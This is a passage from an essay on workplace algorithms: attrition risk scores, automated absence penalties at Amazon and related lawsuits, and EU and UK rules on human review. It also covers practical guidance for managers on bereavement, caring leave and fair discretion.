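The administrator's manager could truthfully say that the score only informed his decision. In California and under Article 22, that may be enough to avoid the rules on automated decisions. The AI Act and the Platform Work Directive close much of this gap because they also cover systems that assist or support a decision, but the AI Act doesn't apply yet and the directive covers only platforms.

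She may also never learn that she has a score. Under the GDPR, every employer has to tell staff what it uses their data for, and she can ask for a copy of hers, which should include the score. But a privacy notice that mentions "workforce planning" gives her little reason to ask. Until December 2027, the clinic has no duty under the AI Act to tell her that it used a score in the promotion decision. Even after that date, if she found out eight months after the promotion, the clinic might already have deleted the logs.

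The third gap concerns reviewers who approve everything. Suppose an HR officer at the clinic must confirm each promotion, and she confirms all 300 in a year. She might have the competence, training and authority that Article 26 requires and never use them. The Act sets no minimum time per case and no expected rate of overrides. An override rate would be a poor test anyway, because a reviewer might agree 300 times with good reason, or change ten decisions at random to look independent. The Amsterdam court used a better test when it asked for evidence of what the reviewers had done, but a court can apply that test only after somebody has sued. The experiments on oversight also suggest that a reviewer can read every case and still follow the system's recommendation.

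### Employers' objections

Employers complain that they can't tell which systems the rules cover. Lewis Silkin's *AI recruitment* calls the AI Act's phrase about decisions affecting the terms of work "somewhat vague" and asks whether the exemption would cover AI that helps to schedule shifts. The Commission has now clarified part of this with examples. A scheduler that gives the best shifts to workers with the best ratings is high-risk, while one that only arranges interview times is exempt. An employer with an attrition model still has to reason by analogy from these examples.

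The complaint about cost has already had some effect, since the EU gave the compliance burden as a reason for the delay. The burden on an employer depends on the duty. Informing staff and training reviewers take roughly the same amount of work whether the model runs once a year or every month, but explanations take more work as more people ask for them. If 1,000 employees miss a promotion each year, one in ten asks why and each answer takes an hour, the employer spends 100 hours a year on explanations. That is modest for an organisation large enough to turn down 1,000 people. A small clinic would have far fewer requests but might have nobody who understands the model well enough to answer them.

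Yusifli, a doctoral researcher, makes the opposite criticism. She argues that the Act depends too heavily on preconditions and treats workplace AI too much like a product-safety problem, which does little to address employers' power over their staff. She wants separate rules for the workplace. Her criticism and the employers' complaint about vagueness can both be right, because unclear rules are expensive to comply with and also make evasion easy.

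An employer can avoid much of the expense by keeping individual scores from anyone who decides on promotions, or by giving managers only ward averages. It would still have to handle the underlying data lawfully, but the administrator's manager would then have had to choose between two people based on their work.

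## When a manager should step in

The law gives some employees a right to a human decision, but employers mostly have to work out when a manager should act. A high risk score is a poor signal, because it may reflect little more than a long commute, and the score won't rise on the day an employee's father has a stroke. The table lists five events that give a manager better reason to step in, with a procedure for each. Its deadlines are practical judgements, and nobody has tested this set of steps in a trial.

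| What has happened | Who acts, and how soon | What to ask | What to record | What to keep out of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An employee mentions a death or a new caring duty | The line manager, the same day | What do you need this week? Who may I tell? | Leave dates, changes to the work, date of the next talk | The reason for the leave and all family details |
| Someone with a steady record changes abruptly | The line manager, within a week | Is anything making work harder at the moment? | Any help the two agree on | The manager's guesses about the cause |
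| An absence rule is about to penalise someone | An HR officer, before the penalty takes effect | Was any of this protected leave or an emergency? | The decision and the reason for it | Absences that should not have counted |
| A risk score is about to affect pay, promotion or dismissal | A senior manager, before the decision | Would the decision be the same without the score? | The evidence, and any use of the score | What the employee says in response |
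| An employee asks for a human decision | Someone who did not make the first decision, within two weeks | What is wrong or missing? | The evidence read, the answer and the reasons | The fact that the employee asked |

The deadline is the same day because people can decide to leave quickly. The office manager resigned three weeks after her father's stroke, so waiting for the next monthly report would have been too late.

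To spot an abrupt change, the manager should compare each employee with their own past record. Five sick days in a month is ordinary for someone with a chronic illness who averages four a month, but very unusual for someone who has taken two a year since 2019. Grief and boredom can look alike, so the manager should start with an open question rather than a warning about performance. If the employee says everything is fine, the manager should drop the subject and ask again in a few weeks.

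A risk score doesn't measure how well someone works, so it is a bad reason to refuse a promotion. A senior manager can check whether the score influenced the decision by asking the line manager to justify it from the employee's work alone. The score is relevant to a retention payment, which is meant to prevent a departure, but a manager should still find out whether money is what the employee wants.

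Family details are best kept out of the model, even though their absence is one reason it fails to flag some people who leave. Deaths and strokes are too rare in one workforce for software to estimate their effect, and the manager already knows about them. Employees would also have good reason to stay silent if mentioning a dying parent could raise their risk score. Analysts still need to know that somebody acted, but a date and a code for "manager acted", stored apart from the model's inputs, are enough.

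### What went wrong at Amazon

Absence rules need particular care because software can penalise someone before any manager notices. The best-documented examples come from Amazon.

In October 2021 The New York Times published an investigation of Amazon's leave system, reproduced in Word & Brown's *Inside Amazon's Worst Human Resources Problem* (2021). Tara Jones, a warehouse worker in Oklahoma with a newborn baby, noticed that $90 of her $540 pay was missing. The error recurred after she reported it, so she wrote to Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos. An internal investigation then found that many other workers had the same problem, and that pay errors might have affected up to 179 other warehouses.

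Some Amazon workers on medical leave lost their jobs because the attendance software recorded their leave as absence, according to The Independent. Internal documents described systems "prone to delay and error". Kelly Nantel, an Amazon spokesperson, said the company was disappointed when any employee had a problem with their leave. The Markup's *An Amazon Warehouse Worker's Life Turned Upside Down After She Was Hospitalized* (2022) described six more workers who had struggled to get adequate leave.

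Amazon Flex drivers, who deliver parcels as contractors, had a similar complaint. In Bloomberg's *Fired by Bot at Amazon* (2021), they said algorithms dismissed them by email even when they had done nothing wrong. Stephen Normandin, a 63-year-old army veteran, was penalised for missing early-morning deliveries to an apartment complex where the gates were locked and the office was shut. Newshub's *Amazon drivers fired by automated emails as algorithm makes judgement calls* (2021) reports that he appealed and lost. Another driver appealed but never received specific examples of her mistakes, so she had little to respond to. Durden's *Amazon Uses Artificial Intelligence To Terminate Delivery Drivers* (2021) quotes Amazon's statement to Bloomberg that it investigated all driver appeals.

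Lawsuits from 2025 and 2026 describe much the same problems in the warehouses. Amazon disputes the claims, and no court has yet decided whether they are true. According to Cayla Lyster's *Class Action Complaint* (2025), Amazon gives hourly staff a balance of unpaid time off and deducts from it whenever someone is late or absent without other approved leave. When the balance falls below zero, a central system emails the employee, who has 48 hours to explain or risk dismissal.

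Workers earn five minutes of this time for each hour worked, according to Jacobin's *Pregnant Workers Say Amazon Is Violating Their Rights* (2026). At that rate, a worker must work 120 hours, or three full-time weeks, to earn back one missed ten-hour shift. An employee who repeatedly has to take a relative to hospital could run out quickly.

Lyster, who works at a warehouse near Syracuse, New York, has a connective-tissue disorder and asked for a chair and for work without ladders. She says Amazon kept her at home without pay for almost six weeks in 2024 while it considered her request, deducted time for those absences and sent her emails threatening to fire her. The leave department told her repeatedly that it was waiting for a manager at her site to reply. During an earlier wait, she drove 45 minutes to the warehouse to swipe her badge so that the system wouldn't deduct time, then drove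 home.

The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission found reasonable cause to believe that Amazon had violated Lyster's rights. CBS News' *Amazon sued in class action lawsuit over workplace absence practices* reports that Amazon called such claims "simply not true" and said a dedicated team reviews each request individually. Law360's *Amazon Beats ADA Bias Claim, But Not Class Retaliation* reports that in July 2026 a judge dismissed the discrimination claim Lyster had brought on behalf of other workers but allowed her retaliation claim on their behalf to continue.

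The case closest to the office manager's involves an assistant manager in Indiana whose wife became seriously ill in November 2025. *Amazon fired manager over hours his family leave covered, lawsuit alleges* (Romero, 2026) gives his account. Amazon approved his family leave in February 2026 but kept marking him absent for hours the leave covered. An HR representative told him he couldn't lose his job while his leave cases were open, but later that month Amazon dismissed him by automated email for negative hours. He says the manager who considered his appeal relied on a single phone call and never read his paperwork.

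In both accounts, someone at the company was involved. Lyster was waiting for a manager, and the man in Indiana had spoken to someone who reassured him. Human involvement does little good if the person can't stop the penalty, or if the penalty goes ahead when that person doesn't reply.

Pregnant workers brought another case in September 2026. One of them, Jennifer Hatch, left work early several times to go to hospital with abdominal pain. She says Amazon deducted the time and later fired her under its attendance policy (Savage (2026), in *Lawsuit*). Another plaintiff says that even visiting HR to correct her record counted against her balance. On 2 December a trade publication reported a separate claim that Amazon had fired a pregnant worker the day after approving her leave (Romero (2026), in *Pregnant Amazon worker claims firing came day after leave approval*).

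Amazon says it approved more than 99.9% of pregnancy-related requests over the past year. That rate is relevant to the claim that Amazon refuses to help people, but it doesn't show how long workers waited or whether the attendance system accounted for the approvals. The worker who complained about her HR visits says Amazon also deducted extra breaks it had approved for her.

Performance rules can fail in the same way. The New Jersey Attorney General's *Complaint and Jury Demand* (2025) alleges that Amazon's automated system disciplines people for low productivity without checking the reason. In one case it describes, an employee had permission to avoid lifting and bending, so he couldn't count the items in the highest and lowest bins, and Amazon gave him written warnings for a "low count rate". Amazon's investigation later traced the warnings to his disability and recommended removing them,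 so human review helped him, but only after he had been disciplined. *Amazon Sued Over ‘Punitive’ Handling of Employee Absences* (Stempel, 2025) reports that Amazon denied the state's claims.

Lyster's lawyers propose that Amazon stop its system from deducting time for protected absences, and that someone review the reasons before any threat of dismissal goes out. Software can do the first by blocking deductions while a leave request is pending. For the second, each penalty should wait until a person approves it. Suppose 20 employees a month reach the limit and the HR officer reviews only 18 of them in time. Requiring her approval would at worst delay the other two penalties, whereas letting penalties go ahead unless she stops them would penalise two people without a check. Reviewing all 20 at 15 minutes each takes five hours a month.

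### What to do after the phone call

When the office manager phoned on 3 March, her manager could have followed six steps.

1. Listen, and ask what she needs this week. Nobody knows on the first day how much care her father will need, so a longer plan can wait.
2. Suspend absence warnings and deadlines. Someone sitting in a hospital may not see an email that demands an answer within 48 hours.
3. Ask HR what leave she can take, and send her the answer in writing. She may not remember much of the phone call.
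4. Give her urgent work to named colleagues. Otherwise she will try to catch up at night, as she did from her father's house.
5. Set a date to talk again within a week, and another about three months later, because her needs will change.
6. Write down the dates and the changes to her work, but not her father's medical condition. If the manager is away, a deputy can then keep the promises without knowing the details.

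Acas, the public body that advises British employers and staff, takes a similar approach to bereavement. According to the law firm Brabners, Acas recommends that employers be sensitive to what each person needs and consider their wellbeing at the time and after they return to work. This advice isn't evidence that more people stay when employers follow it. Trials elsewhere suggest that managers' attention can reduce resignations, but they didn't test it on bereaved staff.

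The manager should not ask whether the office manager plans to resign, because she may not know and may take the question as pressure. The manager also should not ask for medical details that don't affect the arrangements. In the United States, federal disability law requires an employer's medical questions to be "job related and consistent with business necessity". Lyster says Amazon asked her for new medical evidence even though her doctor had already described her condition as permanent.

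### Leave rules should be the same for everyone

Managers need discretion over workloads and deadlines, but they shouldn't make up their own rules for leave that the law or company policy already grants. The table shows the main minimum rights in England, Scotland and Wales, though an employer can always give more.

| What happens | Right in December 2026 | Change due in April 2027 |
|---|---|---|
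| A child under 18 dies | Parental bereavement leave | None |
| A partner or parent dies | Unpaid time off for a dependant's death, with no fixed length | Up to two weeks' unpaid bereavement leave |
| A brother or sister dies | None, unless they were a dependant | Up to two weeks' unpaid bereavement leave |
| A pregnancy ends before 24 weeks | No bereavement leave | Up to two weeks' unpaid leave, including for partners |
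| A relative needs long-term care | Up to one week's unpaid carer's leave a year | None |

In Acas' *Handling bereavement in the workplace*, dependants include an employee's partner, children, parents, household members and people who rely on the employee, such as an elderly neighbour. Employees can take carer's leave from their first day in a job, as the TUC explains in *Are there changes to rights relating to bereavement leave* (2026). McDonald (2026) writes in *Baby loss and employment rights* that the new bereavement leave will also be available from the first day.

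The new right will also cover the death of an adult child and include step, half, adoptive, foster and kinship-care relationships. Employees will be able to take the leave as single days at any time within 56 weeks of the loss, so they could keep a day for the first anniversary. The government still has to put the regulations through Parliament.

The government's case for a legal right to bereavement leave is mainly that employers treat grieving staff unevenly. The UK government's *Factsheet* accepts that most employers respond compassionately, but notes that without a legal right some employees may not get time to grieve. *No one should have to fight for time to grieve* (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, 2026) calls for "a safety net" beyond employers' discretion. More than eight in ten of the employers who responded to the department's consultation supported leave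 after the death of an immediate family member.

In the United States, no federal law gives private-sector employees a general right to bereavement leave, although some states do, including California, Illinois and Oregon. The federal Family and Medical Leave Act (FMLA) gives eligible employees up to 12 weeks a year of unpaid, job-protected leave to care for a seriously ill partner, child or parent. It generally covers people with at least a year's service at an employer with 50 or more staff. This leave ends if the relative dies, so an employee could lose her legal protection before the funeral.

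A manager should therefore grant the full entitlement without judging whether the person was close enough to the relative or seems sad enough. The manager's discretion applies only to what the entitlement doesn't cover. The new British right won't cover a best friend, for example, so an employee whose best friend dies will still depend on the employer's policy or the manager's goodwill.

### When someone else should take over

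Some employees need help because of their manager. The nurse who can't stand her supervisor won't tell him so in a meeting about why she might leave. Lyster says that one of her managers made disparaging remarks about her disability and that his complaint about her accommodations led to the demand for new medical evidence. If that is true, asking him to review her case would have been useless.

Every employee should have a second named contact whom they can approach without giving a reason. If a reason were required, an employee who has a problem with their manager would have to accuse the manager before getting help. HR should also automatically replace the manager as the employee's contact if the employee has complained about the manager or is challenging the manager's decision, or if the manager stands to gain from the outcome. The replacement needs the power to change shifts, approve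 leave and cancel penalties. Otherwise, the employee will have to explain the problem to another person who may be unable to solve it.

The drawback is that the new person may know nothing about the nurse's work and will have to ask the supervisor for some facts. They can ask him who could cover her shifts without also letting him decide whether she deserves the time off.

### A low score and a high score

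Suppose a hospital pharmacy in England runs its attrition model on 1 January 2027. A pharmacist has one of the lowest scores in the department, and a technician has the highest.

| | Pharmacist | Technician |
|---|---|---|
| Risk score | 4% | 45% |
| Main factors | Nine years' service, short commute, recent promotion | Eighteen months' service, long commute, no pay rise |
| What the model suggests | No action | A meeting about staying, perhaps a retention payment |
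| What the manager learns | His partner died on 9 January, and they have a four-month-old daughter | She enjoys the job, and turned down one nearer home in November |
| What the manager decides | Immediate leave, cover for his work and a phased return | No payment, and the same monthly talk as everyone else |
| What the employee decides | To take leave until May, then work three days a week | To stay for now |

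If the manager had only the scores, she would spend Monday 11 January with the technician. But the pharmacist phones that morning, so she calls HR instead to ask how much leave he can take. She had been about to offer two weeks. HR tells her about bereaved partner's paternity leave, which gives a parent in his position the right to up to 52 weeks off, from the first day in a job. The UK government's *Your Parental Leave Rights as a Bereaved Partner* describes this right, which dates only from April 2026. A manager who decided without checking could easily have missed it.

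The manager talks to the technician later that week, without mentioning the score. The technician could be hiding her plans, but the job she turned down is evidence that isn't in the model's data. If leavers are a third as likely as stayers to have turned down such a job, her chance of leaving falls from 45% to about 21%. That is still fairly high, so the monthly talks should continue, but a payment would probably reward her for staying when she already meant to.

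The pharmacist may still resign, since by May he might want to live near his parents. He has no legal right to be paid during the leave, but it would have kept his job open while he decided. If he stays, the hospital won't be able to tell from his case alone whether the help was the reason.

The model runs again on 1 February. The analysts have left his bereavement out of the data, so his score is still about 4%, which is now almost certainly too low. The report to HR should mark the score as unreliable and name the manager handling his case, without giving the reason. Otherwise someone at head office could conclude from the score that he needs no support.

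### Does discretion favour the people managers like?

If a procedure relies on managers, they could give the most help to their favourites. This worry has some basis, since managers in one of the studies described earlier saw more signs of quitting in employees they disliked. There is little direct evidence on who gets extra leave or lighter work after a bereavement, so the size of the problem is unknown.

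Fixed entitlements limit the effect of a manager's bias, because an unpopular employee gets the same two weeks as a popular one. Fixed triggers also help, since the manager has to call everyone who reports a death. But the bias can begin earlier, when employees decide whom to tell. Someone whose boss has never liked her may not mention her mother's illness, so rules about how the boss must respond won't help her. Employees like her have the most need for the second named contact.

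HR can also check the exceptions. Suppose that over two years managers approve 45 of 50 requests for extra leave from people they rate highly, and 30 of 50 from everyone else. A gap between 90% and 60% is too large to put down to chance. It might have a fair explanation, such as the first group asking for shorter leave, so someone should read the cases. Three requests a year to one manager are too few to show a clear pattern, and the check doesn't cover people who never asked.

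Removing managers' discretion would not make the system fair either. An attendance rule that ignores reasons applies equally to everyone but still falls hardest on people who are ill or caring for someone. Its one advantage is that it is written down, so staff and courts can challenge it, while a manager's favouritism may leave no record.

Employers can rely less on managers' discretion by turning common exceptions into rules. If managers approve 12 requests in a year for leave after the death of a close friend, the employer should add this leave to the policy so that later requests don't depend on having a sympathetic manager.
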